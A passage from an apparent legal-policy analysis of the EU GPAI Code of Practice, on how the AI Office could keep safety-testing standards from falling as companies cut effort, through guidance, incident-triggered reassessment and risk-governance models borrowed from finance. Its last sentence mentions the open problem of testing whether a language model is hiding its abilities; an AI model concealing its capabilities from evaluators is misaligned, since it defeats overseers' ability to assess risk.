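| All halve their original effort | 5, 10, 10, 15, 20 | 10 | 20 | 40 |

If the Office compared companies with the middle company, an improvement by the leader would not change the standard, and a general decline would halve it. If the Office compared them with the current best company, the standard would reflect the leader's improvement but would still fall from 40 days to 20 in a general decline. Only a comparison with the best method so far would keep the standard at 40 days.

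The third approach fits the words "state of the art" best, since a method does not become less advanced when companies stop using it. But the companies could reply that better tools now find the same problems in half the time. They might be right, and the Code's recital on efficiency would support them. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2024 for testing less often.

The AI Office would therefore have to compare what the tests found, which is much harder than counting days. If it relied mainly on the companies' own reports, it could come to accept their shared practices as compliance, as the theory of legal endogeneity predicts.

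### What could stop a general decline

Signatories have agreed to interpret the safety chapter in line with any guidance the AI Office gives on the Act and with the chapter's purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. The Office could therefore use guidance to explain that it still expects a particular kind of test, even if several companies have dropped it. Issuing guidance would be quicker than changing the Code, but the Office would need enough technical staff to know which tests still work.

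A signatory also has to reassess its framework early if a serious incident or near miss, even one involving another company's similar model, suggests that its own models' risks are unacceptable. One company's failure could therefore increase what others have to do.

Revising the Code would let the drafters replace vague requirements with fixed minimums. It would also reopen the negotiations described earlier, and companies could refuse to sign a stricter version. Refusing is less useful to them because the Commission can issue binding common rules if a code proves inadequate.

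Another possibility is to borrow standards from industries that AI companies do not control. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) does this for Commitment 8, which covers who manages risk inside a company. Like the "three lines" model in finance, the commitment separates owning risks, monitoring them, and checking that the system works.

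The report interprets these requirements by their wording, legal context and purpose. It also applies the general principles of EU law that duties should be proportionate and that rules should be read so that they have practical effect. It then relates the measures to best practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the results into priorities for companies and a detailed checklist.

This gives the AI Office a standard that AI companies cannot lower by changing their habits. If every developer put the same executive in charge of both releasing models and checking their risks, the Office could still point to industries that separate those jobs. The approach will be harder to extend to the Code's technical requirements. Banks and airlines have long divided responsibility for risk, but they have no established test for whether a language model is hiding its abilities.
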